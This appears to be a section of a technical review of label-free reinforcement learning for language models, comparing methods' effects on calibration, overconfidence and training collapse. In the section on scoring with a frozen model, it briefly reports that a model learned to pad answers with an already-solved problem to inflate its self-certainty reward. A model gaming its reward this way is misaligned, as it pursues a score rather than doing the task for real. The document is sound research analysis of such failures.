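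The starting models were already badly overconfident. The team asked Qwen3-4B to state its confidence as a number between 0 and 1 after each answer. It was right on 80.6% of MATH-500 with an average confidence of 0.98, on 20.4% of AIME 2024 with an average of 0.95, and on 1.4% of SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, with an average of 0.93. ECE can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so it was at least about 0.91 on SimpleQA.

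The same experiments include a label-free baseline with complete figures before and after training. It adapts RLCR, a method that rewards correct answers and subtracts the squared difference between the model's stated confidence and the outcome. The baseline, Pseudo-RLCR, puts the majority vote in place of the answer key:

$$r = m - (c-m)^2$$

Here $c$ is the stated confidence, and $m$ is 1 if the rollout's answer matches the majority and 0 if it does not. A majority answer stated with confidence 0.9 earns 0.99, and a minority answer with the same confidence earns −0.81. For a given answer, the model does best by claiming certainty if it is the majority answer, right or wrong, and zero confidence otherwise. Each model trained on the unlabelled benchmark questions and then answered the same questions:

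| Model and benchmark | Accuracy (%) | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, AMC | 59.4 → 74.4 | 0.383 → 0.158 | 0.703 → 0.698 |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 | 20.4 → 26.7 | 0.739 → 0.595 | 0.652 → 0.574 |
| Qwen3-4B, Natural Questions | 8.6 → 10.9 | 0.859 → 0.836 | 0.705 → 0.688 |
| Qwen3-4B, HotpotQA | 9.6 → 11.0 | 0.831 → 0.853 | 0.703 → 0.554 |
| Qwen3-8B, AMC | 62.8 → 72.5 | 0.338 → 0.249 | 0.651 → 0.735 |
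| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 21.7 → 31.3 | 0.753 → 0.450 | 0.642 → 0.744 |
| Qwen3-8B, Natural Questions | 9.6 → 15.5 | 0.873 → 0.751 | 0.624 → 0.553 |
| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA | 12.8 → 14.0 | 0.822 → 0.847 | 0.596 → 0.553 |

ECE fell in six of the eight cases, and AUROC also fell in six, but not the same six. On AIME 2024, ECE fell by much more than accuracy rose, so the models must have learned to state lower confidence. This makes sense because rollouts on hard mathematics often disagree on the answer, and the reward penalizes confidence when they do. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, ECE rose even though accuracy improved slightly. The models probably became more confident while still getting more than 85% of the answers wrong.

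Majority voting can therefore go along with a lower ECE when the reward also covers stated confidence. TTRL and SRT don't reward stated confidence. The closest equivalent to them is an ablation by Zhang and colleagues that kept only the majority-vote reward for correctness. Accuracy held up, but calibration was substantially worse than with both rewards.

### RLSF's improvement

The best evidence that rewarding confidence can improve calibration comes from RLSF, which ranks responses by the gap between the top two probabilities at each answer token. Van Niekerk and colleagues measured ECE from token probabilities, using the tokens of the final answer in arithmetic and the token of the chosen option in multiple-choice questions.

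They compared RLSF with the untrained model under greedy decoding and with a method that picks the most confident of ten responses. On arithmetic they also compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), using an existing reward model. All figures are percentages:

| Model and benchmark | Accuracy, untrained → RLSF (PPO) | ECE, untrained | ECE, best of ten | ECE, RLHF | ECE, RLSF (PPO) | ECE, RLSF (preference optimization) |
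|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MultiArith | 79.4 → 78.1 | 20.8 | 22.2 | 23.2 | 18.4 | 25.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 53.7 → 58.6 | 42.9 | 41.5 | 51.2 | 41.9 | 38.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, MultiArith | 98.1 → 98.8 | 7.4 | 4.1 | 12.7 | 7.8 | 10.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B, GSM8K | 85.6 → 88.1 | 12.2 | 10.9 | 17.8 | 12.5 | 17.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B, ARC Easy | 97.0 → 97.0 | 16.1 | 3.0 | – | 5.1 | 18.8 |
| Phi-2, CommonsenseQA | 54.5 → 61.1 | 25.1 | 23.1 | – | 19.6 | 30.9 |

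The Qwen model had learned long reasoning by imitating DeepSeek-R1. MultiArith consists of arithmetic word problems, and ARC Easy of elementary science questions.

With PPO, RLSF lowered expected calibration error (ECE) relative to the untrained model in four of six comparisons. Its ECE was 5 to 9 points lower than RLHF's in all four comparisons between the two. Preference optimization on the same ranked pairs raised ECE in five of six cases, so the effect on calibration did not depend on the confidence signal alone.

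Van Niekerk and colleagues conclude that RLSF helps most when a model starts out poorly calibrated, but their figures don't fit that pattern well. On GSM8K, the poorly calibrated Qwen model improved its ECE by only 0.9 points while its accuracy rose by 5. If the model was overconfident, the accuracy gain alone should have lowered ECE by about 5 points, so its confidence probably rose too. The largest improvement, 11 points, came from Gemma on ARC Easy, which they chose as their well-calibrated case.

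The Gemma result also has an unusual explanation. ECE is the sum of an overconfident part, from bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, and an underconfident part. Confidence can't exceed 1, so the overconfident part can't be larger than the error rate:

$$\sum_{m:\,\mathrm{conf}(B_m)>\mathrm{acc}(B_m)} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\big(\mathrm{conf}(B_m)-\mathrm{acc}(B_m)\big) \;\le\; 1-\mathrm{acc}$$

Gemma answered 97.0% of the ARC Easy questions correctly before training, so overconfidence could account for at most 3 points of its ECE of 16.1. At least 13 points came from underconfidence. RLSF reduced the ECE to 5.1 by making the model more confident, as one would expect from a confidence reward. The best-of-ten method, which also selects for confidence, reduced ECE to 3.0 without any training.

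Phi-2 on CommonsenseQA is a different case, with ECE falling by 5.5 points and accuracy rising by 6.7. If Phi-2 was overconfident throughout, its average confidence hardly changed, and the higher accuracy explains the whole improvement in ECE.

### Intuitor's separation of right and wrong answers

Zhao and colleagues compared the self-certainty of correct and incorrect answers on MATH500 after training with Intuitor and with ordinary GRPO. They used the Mann–Whitney U test, whose statistic is the AUROC multiplied by the number of pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. The model trained with Intuitor had the lowest p-value and the largest effect size, even though its self-certainty was higher overall.

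This is evidence only of discrimination. The test result depends on the order of the scores, not their values, so adding 5 to every self-certainty score would not change it. Self-certainty scores also cannot be compared with accuracy to measure calibration, because a score of 15 does not imply any particular chance that an answer is right.

The separation may also come mostly from differences between problems, as with any AUROC over a whole test set. Zhao and colleagues evaluate with greedy decoding, which produces one answer per problem, so their results can't show whether self-certainty separates right from wrong rollouts of the same problem, as GRPO requires.

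In the programming experiments of Jin, Zhao and colleagues, the scores of correct and incorrect solutions instead overlapped more after self-certainty training than after training on test cases. They measured this at step 105, whereas Intuitor's mathematics run had only 58 updates. The scores may get better at separating correct from incorrect solutions early in training and worse later, but the tasks and starting models also differed.

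### Overconfidence after training with labels

If ordinary training with an answer key also makes models overconfident, the internal reward can't take all the blame. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO and correct answers for about 120 steps. They point out that ECE can fall simply because accuracy rises, so they also report positive calibration error (PCE), the overconfident part of ECE. These are the averages over five mathematics benchmarks:

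| Source of confidence | Accuracy (%) | ECE | PCE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 49.0 → 60.4 | 0.311 → 0.248 | 0.312 → 0.362 | 0.796 → 0.749 |
| Stated confidence | 46.4 → 57.4 | 0.435 → 0.372 | 0.426 → 0.363 | 0.609 → 0.532 |

Calibration as measured by ECE improved for both token probabilities and stated confidence, but token probabilities became more overconfident as measured by PCE. Discrimination got worse for both, and stated confidence ended up barely better than chance at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones. Ma and colleagues also found that average confidence from token probabilities on AIME 2024 rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98.

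The sizes of these effects are doubtful because the reported figures are inconsistent. By the published formula, PCE is one part of ECE and can't exceed it, yet after training PCE was 0.362 and ECE was 0.248. The team may have averaged the gaps over only the answers in overconfident bins. The confidence curve is also inconsistent with the ECE. Average confidence can be at most accuracy plus ECE, which on AIME 2024 is 0.74 before training and 0.80 afterwards, but the reported averages are 0.88 and 0.98. The curve and the ECE must therefore use different measures of confidence or different answers.

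Training with labels does not always damage discrimination. On three programming benchmarks, AUROC rose from 0.634 to 0.693, from 0.659 to 0.788 and from 0.802 to 0.821.

Ma and colleagues argue that overconfidence follows from the structure of the training objective. They claim in one proposition that, without an entropy bonus, any optimal model puts all its probability on a single correct solution. That can't be right, because a model that divides its probability among several correct solutions also earns the full reward.

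Their second argument is that improving accuracy and improving calibration pull an overconfident model in opposite directions. Let $a$ be the model's accuracy on a problem, $c$ its average confidence, $R$ a rollout's correctness (1 or 0) and $\phi$ its confidence. In their idealized setting, a small step towards higher accuracy raises $a$ in proportion to $\mathrm{Var}(R)$ and $c$ in proportion to $\mathrm{Cov}(R,\phi)$. The overconfidence $c-a$ therefore changes in proportion to

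$$\mathrm{Cov}(R,\phi) - \mathrm{Var}(R)$$

The published derivation accounts for the rise in confidence but treats accuracy as fixed. Suppose the model solves a problem 27.5% of the time and its confidence has a variance of 0.006, the value Ma and colleagues report before training. Then the variance of correctness, $\mathrm{Var}(R)$, is 0.20, and the covariance between correctness and confidence is at most 0.035. Accuracy would rise at least 5.7 times as fast as confidence, and the gap between them would shrink.

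This helps to explain why ECE falls under ordinary GRPO, but it does not apply to problems that the model never solves. On those, rewards from an answer key produce no update, whereas a confidence reward still favours the most confident wrong answers. Training without labels should therefore inflate confidence more on these problems.

### Entropy collapse and miscalibration

In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) also found that confidence rose during training with labels. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO-17k, the set that He and colleagues used for their long runs. Before training, correct responses generally had a higher average log-probability per token than incorrect ones. After GRPO, both averages had risen and the gap between them had narrowed.

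The team then added a term to the objective that rewards or penalizes entropy. With a coefficient of −0.001, which pushes entropy down, the overconfidence and the overlap were worse than under plain GRPO. With 0.001 they were milder, and with 0.002 milder still. The runs where they were worse also lost more entropy.

The researchers changed entropy deliberately, so this is stronger evidence than a correlation. But the entropy term acts directly on token probabilities, so a confidence measure computed from those probabilities would very likely change too. Jin and colleagues judged calibration by how well log-probabilities separated right from wrong answers, which measures discrimination. The experiment does not show whether vote share or stated confidence would also change.

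When the team kept entropy near its starting level with an adaptive version of the same term, accuracy on AIME 2024 continued to rise and ended higher than in the run without it. Accuracy can therefore improve during training without an increase in confidence.

He et al. saw entropy fall faster on this dataset when the reward came from majority voting than when it came from the answer key. If calibration worsens as entropy falls, majority voting should damage it sooner, at least as measured from token probabilities. Neither team tested this.

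### Confidence in the final answer token

Many applications need only the probability of the final answer. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, an Amazon study by Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, examined this probability in Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The models answered multiple-choice commonsense questions and judged whether prompts were safe. The researchers trained them on 500 examples per task with correct labels and tested them on four datasets.

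GRPO lowered ECE in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. On CommonsenseQA, for example, the smallest model's ECE fell from 29.9% to 24.4% as its accuracy rose from 67.5% to 73.7%. Yaldiz and colleagues attribute the drop in ECE largely to higher accuracy, and the figures support this explanation. If all of the ECE comes from overconfidence, average confidence equals accuracy plus ECE. Calculated this way, average confidence was between 97% and 99% before training and between 98% and 100% after it, and it rose in 11 of the 12 cases.

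To find out why reinforcement learning didn't help, the team sampled 64 responses per question from the models before this training. The probability of the answer token exceeded 0.99 in 95% to 99.9% of the responses, whether or not the answer was correct. GRPO can only reinforce responses that the model already produces, and almost none of these had moderate confidence.

They then replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning from another question that led to a different answer. In 92% to 100% of cases, the model switched to the answer implied by the new text, again with a probability close to 1. The final token apparently copies the conclusion of the preceding reasoning. Its probability reflects how clearly the text points to an answer and gives little information about whether the text is right.

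The model's uncertainty may still appear as disagreement between rollouts. Suppose a model reasons its way to A in six of ten rollouts and to B in the other four. It could assign a probability of 0.99 to its answer token in every rollout, but the vote share of A would be 0.6. Detecting this uncertainty would require sampling several responses.

In the same study, by contrast, models trained by ordinary supervised learning to answer directly, without reasoning, had an ECE between 3.5% and 12%. These models have no reasoning to copy an answer from, so the probability of the answer token has to reflect their uncertainty about the question itself.

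### Stated confidence that hardly moves

Stated confidence can also stay high while accuracy changes. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes an attempt to train Qwen3-14B on trivia questions with rewards for both correct answers and accurate confidence. It reports calibration over the 437-step run in windows of about 43 steps. Average stated confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93, while accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. ECE ranged from 0.12 to 0.22, matching the gap between confidence and accuracy to within 0.001 in every window, even though the way the model expressed its confidence barely changed. The researchers had tuned the run only lightly, so better settings might have worked.

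ECE can improve while confidence becomes less useful for telling correct answers from incorrect ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tracks three methods that use labels to reward calibrated stated confidence. During training, ECE and the Brier score (the average squared difference between confidence and correctness) improved, but AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates correct from incorrect answers, got worse. The models tried few different confidence values per question, so training had little variation to learn from.

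### Why the results can all hold

The four ways of reading confidence give different pictures:

| Reading | Training with labels | Training without labels |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities over the whole solution | Rise; separation of right and wrong answers worsens in mathematics and improves in programming | Rise; separation better after Intuitor's short mathematics run, worse in longer programming runs |
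| Probability of the answer token | Close to 1 before and after in Qwen3 | ECE better in four of six cases with RLSF and PPO |
| Stated confidence | Stays high; ECE mostly follows accuracy | ECE better in six of eight cases with Pseudo-RLCR, AUROC worse in six |
| Vote share | No ECE in these experiments | Rises towards 1 on the training problems, whether the answer is right or wrong |

RLSF's result and the evidence of inflation are compatible because the models started with different levels of confidence. A reward for confidence helps an underconfident model, as Gemma was on ARC Easy. It can't help in the same way when nearly every answer already has a probability above 0.99, as in the Amazon experiments. RLSF also takes its confidence scores from a frozen copy of the model, which avoids the loop in which rising confidence leads to more reward.

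The position of the answer in the response may also affect calibration. Van Niekerk and colleagues show a commonsense question that the model answered wrongly both before and after RLSF, though its probability for the wrong option fell from 0.993 to 0.712. Both responses give the option before the explanation, so the option's probability could not have been copied from the reasoning. The Qwen model in their arithmetic experiments had learned to reason at length before answering, and its ECE on GSM8K barely changed. This matches the Amazon finding, but one example and one model are weak evidence.

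The evidence on vote share is indirect but more worrying. When Wang and colleagues' model collapsed on AIME 2025, its answers became nearly unanimous and its accuracy fell to zero, so its ECE by vote share must have been close to 1. Token probabilities might not show this miscalibration, because they can be high before the rollouts start to agree.

### An experiment to separate the effects

A decisive test would train copies of the same model on the same problems for the same number of steps, changing only the reward. One copy's reward would be based on the answer key, and the others' on majority vote, self-certainty or token-level entropy. Another copy would need random rewards, because GRPO's clipping rule can sharpen a model even when the reward contains no information.

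The clipping limits and the number of updates per batch would have to be identical, since a difference in either could be mistaken for an effect of the reward. Jin, Gao and colleagues found that raising the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28 stopped entropy from collapsing, and that more updates per batch made entropy fall faster under the usual limits. It would also help to start from one underconfident model and one overconfident model, since the direction of the initial error seems to matter so much.

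To measure calibration directly, the researchers would sample perhaps 32 answers to each problem in a fixed labelled set at every checkpoint, then compute ECE and AUROC separately for token probability, stated confidence and vote share. They should also split ECE into its overconfident and underconfident parts and measure AUROC within each problem. The log of the Qwen3-14B run on trivia questions is a good example to follow, except that its metrics were computed on the current training rollouts, so changes in question difficulty could look like changes in calibration.

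The standard error of accuracy also depends on the size of the labelled set. It is at most 2.2 points with 500 independent problems but can be 9 points with the 30 problems of one AIME, and sampling more answers to the same 30 problems does little to reduce it.

The copies should be compared at equal accuracy as well as at equal steps, because ECE falls when accuracy rises even if confidence doesn't change. If the copy trained with the answer key became as overconfident as the label-free copies at the same accuracy, reinforcement learning itself would be the likely cause. If the label-free copies were clearly more overconfident, the difference would measure how much overconfidence the internal reward adds.

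Part of this would take very little compute. He et al. already sampled 32 answers to every benchmark problem during their long training runs on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, both with the answer key and with majority voting. If they kept those answers, they could compute the ECE of the vote share at each checkpoint without retraining.

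## Tests of remedies

He and colleagues tuned the settings of five internal rewards and still saw training degrade under nearly every combination, so researchers have tried larger changes. Some rework the confidence signal, some give it less weight when it seems unreliable, and some check the answers in another way. Others use labels to train calibration directly. Most of these experiments measured accuracy. Four of the best-documented methods, by Lu and colleagues, Joarder and colleagues, Lin and colleagues and Wang and colleagues, were published without a calibration metric, so the evidence about their effect on calibration is indirect.

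### Scoring with the current model or a frozen one

Intuitor computes self-certainty with the current model at each update. Zhao and colleagues compared this with scoring every rollout with a frozen copy of the starting model. After about 100 updates, the model trained on the frozen copy's scores had learned to add a second problem, which it had already solved, to its answers. This raised its score because such text is easy to predict. Its responses got longer and its accuracy collapsed, while the run scored by the current model stayed stable.

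Scoring with the current model removed this shortcut but did not prevent collapse in longer runs. All the Intuitor runs that later fell to zero accuracy used it. Joarder and colleagues saw the same collapse with Qwen2.5-7B, which kept roughly its starting accuracy through step 80 but scored 0.0% on GSM8K and MATH500 from step 100 onward.

### Comparing certainty at several levels

Lu and colleagues suspected that a single average loses too much information about how certainty varies within a response. Their method, Selective Internal Feedback (SIF), sorts each response's tokens by self-certainty and takes the average in each of ten 100-token windows, spread from most to least certain. One response beats another if its average is higher in at least eight windows. A response earns a reward of 1 if it beats at least three quarters of the others for the same problem, and 0 otherwise.

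With eight responses, a winner must beat six of the other seven, and at most two can do so. Two responses can't both beat each other, so three winners would have to beat one another in a circle, which the eight-window rule makes impossible.

SIF also excludes responses shorter than 550 tokens from training. In Joarder and colleagues' runs, self-certainty training ended with the model producing templates of about 100 tokens. The cutoff would exclude these, but it would also exclude short correct solutions.

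Lu and colleagues trained three models on the MATH training problems for one pass of 115 steps. They tested SIF at its last checkpoint as well as its best one, but tested the other methods only at the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy. These are the average accuracies over 12 benchmarks, in percent:

| Model | Before | Intuitor, best | Majority vote, best | SIF, last | SIF, best | Answer key, best |
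|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 24.7 | 24.9 | 27.1 | 26.2 | 26.9 | 27.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 24.0 | 34.5 | 35.6 | 39.2 | 39.1 | 36.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.2 | 43.5 | 43.7 | 45.3 | 46.6 | 43.8 |

The comparison favours the other methods, because choosing their best checkpoints required labels. SIF's last checkpoint still beat Intuitor on all three models and majority voting on two. It also beat training with the answer key on both Qwen models, which is more surprising because the answer key contains more information about correctness. Some of SIF's gain therefore probably came from something other than that information. For example, when all eight answers are right, an answer key gives them equal rewards and the model isn't updated, but SIF can still update it.

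Two controls tested whether simpler changes to Intuitor would work as well as SIF. One gave a reward of 1 to the two responses with the highest average self-certainty and 0 to the other six. With this reward, Qwen3-1.7B reached 75.9% validation accuracy at step 20 but fell to 6.1% by step 115. The other control kept Intuitor's reward but discarded a random share of the responses. Accuracy peaked at about 73% at every discard rate, and ended at 0% with 10% discarded, 3.1% with 20% and 15.1% with 40%. So neither coarser rewards nor fewer responses explain SIF's stability.

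The effect of the length rule is less clear. In a separate comparison, Intuitor peaked at 69.7% and ended at 62.7%. Adding the 550-token minimum raised the final figure to 65.2%, compared with 72.7% for SIF. But Intuitor lost only seven points without the rule, so the comparison doesn't show whether a length rule alone could prevent a complete collapse.

Lu and colleagues also constructed a small mathematical example in which accuracy rises and then falls under self-certainty training. The model begins its answer in one of three ways, with probabilities 0.80, 0.19 and 0.01. Only the second leads to the right answer. The most common opening has the lowest self-certainty and the rarest has the highest. Training first moves probability from the common opening to the correct one, whose share rises to 51.5%. It then moves probability to the rare opening, and accuracy falls to zero while self-certainty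 keeps rising. GRPO bounds the size of every advantage in this example, so oversized updates can't be the cause of the fall. Smaller steps would produce the same rise and fall more slowly.

SIF's test-time experiments give some indirect evidence about confidence. Lu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on unlabelled benchmark questions for 80 steps. On MATH500, single-attempt accuracy rose from 50.0% to 69.3%, and the chance of at least one correct answer in eight attempts rose from 85.2% to 88.6%. The two final figures would be equal if the model always gave the same answer to a given problem. They differ by 19 points, so on at least 19% of problems some of the eight attempts were right and others were wrong. After 80 steps, a user could therefore still spot some errors from vote share, the fraction of attempts that agree on an answer, though how well this works is unknown.

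### Using all of the votes

*Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* proposes DARE, which computes rewards from the whole distribution of answers instead of only the most common one. DARE also adds a bonus for exploring less common answers and prunes the distribution to reduce noise. It reached higher accuracy than majority voting on AIME 2024 and AMC.

How much a graded reward changes depends on how many different answers the rollouts give. If there are only two, GRPO's normalization gives a plain vote-share reward exactly the same advantages as a majority vote, because any two reward values normalize to the same pair. With three answers, the runner-up does better. Suppose four of eight rollouts give A, three give B and one gives C:

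| Answer | Rollouts | Advantage, majority vote | Advantage, vote share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| B | 3 | −1.00 | −0.26 |
| C | 1 | −1.00 | −2.32 |

A correct runner-up therefore loses probability more slowly, which gives it a better chance of winning a later vote. But A still has the only positive advantage, so if A is wrong, its majority still grows. DARE's bonus could offset a minority answer's lower advantage, but it would then also work against correct majorities.

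Rewarding answers by their vote share didn't prevent collapse in Joarder and colleagues' run on a large training set. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 75.0% on GSM8K at step 60 and 71.8% at step 120, but 0.0% at step 140. DARE's experiments used small sets of test questions, where majority voting is often stable too.

### Combining votes with self-certainty

A vote depends only on the final answer, while self-certainty depends only on the tokens leading up to it. Joarder and colleagues combined the two rewards so that a model exploiting one might score lower on the other. Their method normalizes each reward separately within the group of rollouts and adds them with equal weight. When they added the raw rewards without normalizing each one first, self-certainty dominated the updates by about a factor of ten because its scale is larger.

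The combination delayed collapse but did not prevent it. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K accuracy stayed between 65% and 73% through step 200, then fell from 56.6% to 1.1% between steps 240 and 260. Voting alone had collapsed about 120 steps earlier.

They therefore added a penalty called KL-Cov, which applies to the 2% of tokens with the largest product of two quantities: how far the token's log-probability is above average and how far its advantage is above average. Updates to tokens that are already likely and well rewarded reduce entropy the most. KL-Cov penalizes any change in the selected tokens' log-probability since the model wrote the rollout. The other 98% follow the usual GRPO rule.

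This table gives the accuracy at the end of training as a percentage of each run's peak ("combined" is the combined reward with KL-Cov):

| Model | Steps | GSM8K, Intuitor | GSM8K, combined | GSM8K, answer key | MATH500, Intuitor | MATH500, combined | MATH500, answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 340 | 0.0 | 88.9 | 97.7 | 0.0 | 92.0 | 94.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 340 | 0.0 | 95.2 | 98.0 | 1.3 | 97.2 | 98.8 |
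| Qwen2.5-7B | 240 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 99.1 | 0.0 | 97.6 | 96.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 200 | 80.9 | 97.8 | 99.0 | 81.5 | 95.8 | 97.9 |

This is good evidence that KL-Cov extends the stable period, and the result held across a 200-fold range of penalty strengths. However, the longest runs ended only about 80 steps after the version without KL-Cov collapsed, and each result comes from a single run. An earlier version of the paper called the method "collapse-free" in its title, and the current version calls it "collapse-resistant", which fits the evidence better.

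In their main accuracy comparison, Joarder and colleagues test every method at step 160, well past Intuitor's peak at steps 40 to 60. At step 160, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 22.4% on GSM8K with Intuitor and 68.3% with the full method. But the vote-share run had already reached 75.0% at step 60, about the same as the model trained with the answer key at step 160 (74.9%). So on this benchmark, stopping a simpler method early would have worked at least as well as the full method.

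KL-Cov might also help calibration, since Jin, Gao and colleagues found that keeping entropy higher reduced overconfidence as measured from token probabilities. But the vote half of the reward still pushes rollouts towards agreement, so vote share could become inflated anyway.

### Giving less weight to doubtful votes

*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* proposes TTRL-Guard, which adjusts training on each problem according to its flip rate. It has three parts:

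- **Reward scaling.** TTRL-Guard lowers a problem's weight as its flip rate rises, down to half if the majority answer changed at every recent step. It lowers the weight further if one answer wins by a wide margin while the flip rate is still high.
- **Minority protection.** While the flip rate is above 0.3, any losing answer with at least eight of 32 rollouts earns a small reward.
- **Skipped updates.** If a problem's majority answer was once unstable and the winner now averages more than half of the votes, TTRL-Guard skips the update with probability 0.7. It skips at most a quarter of the problems.

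Reward scaling can work because the full training objective multiplies both each problem's rewards and its loss by the same weight. Scaling the rewards alone would do nothing, because GRPO's normalization cancels any factor shared by a whole group.

Lin and colleagues tested TTRL-Guard with the same outcome classes they used to track losses under TTRL. These are percentages of MATH-500 problems:

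| Model | Method | Degraded or Marginal Degraded | Stable Always Right | Always Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | TTRL | 60.2 | 2.8 | 36.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | TTRL-Guard | 28.0 | 32.0 | 35.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | TTRL | 15.8 | 63.0 | 20.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | TTRL-Guard | 5.4 | 68.0 | 22.0 |

TTRL-Guard roughly halved the Llama model's losses and cut the Qwen model's by two thirds. It hardly changed the share of problems that stayed wrong throughout, which are the ones where a model is most likely to become confidently wrong. Average accuracy on the remaining Degraded problems also fell further, by 0.75 for the Llama model compared with 0.63 under TTRL.

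The size of the improvement is uncertain for the same reason as the size of the original losses. The Llama model's reported accuracy with TTRL-Guard is 57.3%, up from 52.1% with TTRL, but the outcome classes and their average changes in accuracy imply at most about 49%. These results can't both be right unless Lin and colleagues measured the reported accuracy and the outcome classes at different points in training.

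Lin and colleagues trained for 30 passes over MATH-500, or about 1,900 steps, in runs much longer than SIF's or Joarder and colleagues', and they averaged five runs. The Qwen model's accuracy gains were modest. On AMC it scored 53.8% with TTRL-Guard and 52.4% with TTRL, a difference of about one problem out of 83. On AIME 2025 it improved from 15.6% to 24.1%, or about 2.5 problems out of 30.

Lin and colleagues used labels to choose their default settings. They varied the main setting of each mechanism on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and MATH-500 and kept the values that gave the best accuracy. They warn that settings tuned on one dataset may do worse on another. Someone without labels could not retune them for a new dataset.

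Wang and colleagues propose another way to handle close votes, called PC-Dr.DPO. It pairs a rollout that has the chosen answer with one that does not, and trains the model to prefer the first. When the majority is weak, it gives more weight to pairs that the model already ranks in the intended order. Those pairs produce smaller updates, so a close vote should change the model less.

For example, suppose the model assigns probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 to the intended order of three pairs. The method weights each pair in proportion to its probability raised to the power $1/\beta_x$, where $\beta_x$ is proportional to the vote share. With $\beta_x=1$, the weighted average of the remaining errors (0.1, 0.5 and 0.8) is 0.31. With $\beta_x=0.5$ it is 0.22, so the bound on the size of the update is about 30% lower.

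However, this weighting has no effect on the first update of each round, so it can only matter if a round contains several updates. PC-Dr.DPO measures preferences relative to the model that generated the rollouts, and at the start of a round the model in training is identical to it. Every pair then has a probability of 0.5 and gets the same weight, whatever the vote share. In an ablation on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, replacing the variable $\beta_x$ with a constant lowered accuracy from 45.8% to 42.0% on AMC (about three problems) and from 73.3% to 72.3% on MATH-500 (about five problems).

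PC-Dr.DPO also saves the rollouts for a problem the first time they all give the same answer. If a later vote picks a different answer, it trains the model to reproduce the saved rollouts, even if their answer is wrong. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's accuracy on MATH-500 was 58.4% with this cache and 56.3% without it.

Wang and colleagues report that PC-Dr.DPO matched or beat the strongest baseline in 24 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark. Of those 24, it was better in 18 and tied in four, and the other two are AIME 2025 runs in which all the methods collapsed. All methods had the same training budget, and Wang and colleagues compared final checkpoints, so higher scores that baselines reached earlier in training did not count.

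The results on MMLU-Pro mathematics are more impressive. In these runs of about 3,400 steps, PC-Dr.DPO improved all three models that TTRL had damaged:

| Model | Before | TTRL | PC-Dr.DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 39.5 | 10.9 | 45.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 53.6 | 46.0 | 64.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 43.5 | Collapse | 45.8 |

This suggests that something in PC-Dr.DPO prevents collapse on long multiple-choice runs. It may not be the reliability weighting, since the method also differs from TTRL in its training algorithm, its cache and how it chooses pseudo-labels. The ablations covered only AMC and MATH-500. Wang and colleagues' theory predicts the collapses on AIME 2025, because treating close votes carefully does not remove false majorities.

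### Stopping early

Early stopping is the simplest remedy, and many published results depend on it. It avoids the later collapse if someone can tell when accuracy has peaked, which normally requires labelled problems. A few hundred would be enough to detect a collapse, but not to choose between checkpoints whose accuracies differ by only a percentage point or two.

Signals that need no labels are less reliable. Lu and colleagues trained Intuitor with rules that excluded responses once their self-certainty, the variance of their self-certainty, or their entropy crossed a threshold. They set the thresholds using the point at which accuracy began to fall in a preliminary run, so even these rules relied on labels indirectly. The limit on self-certainty raised final accuracy from 62.7% to 64.3%, and the limit on variance raised it to 65.6%, but the limit on entropy lowered it to 61.4%.

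Stopping training when accuracy peaks may also be too late for calibration. In the earlier example of an underconfident model, confidence matches accuracy best after one full update, but single-sample accuracy keeps rising after that. A developer who cares about calibration would need to track it separately.

### Checking answers by another route

Correcting a false majority requires information that the votes don't contain. Liao and colleagues try to get it by having a language model write a program to check each rollout. An interpreter runs the program, and rollouts that pass get extra weight in the vote. They report improvements over TTRL on MATH-500, AMC and AIME 2024.

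The interpreter does the arithmetic, but the model writes the program. If the model misreads the problem, its program may confirm the same mistake. The checks' accuracy, about 73% for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, also limits how many votes they can overturn. In the earlier invented problem, 11 rollouts gave the wrong answer 113 and four gave the right answer 204. If the check has a 73% chance of judging each rollout correctly, about 2.9 of the right rollouts and 3.0 of the wrong ones would pass, so on average no amount of extra weight would let 204 win. With a perfect check, only the four right rollouts would pass, and counting each three times would be enough. More generally, at 73% accuracy and assuming independent errors, extra weight can help only if the right answer has at least 37% as many votes as the wrong one.

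He and colleagues tested self-checking by training models on Countdown puzzles, which require combining given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. They rewarded each model according to its own judgement of whether its solution was correct. The reward dropped early in training but then recovered, which is more encouraging than the steady decline they saw with internal rewards.

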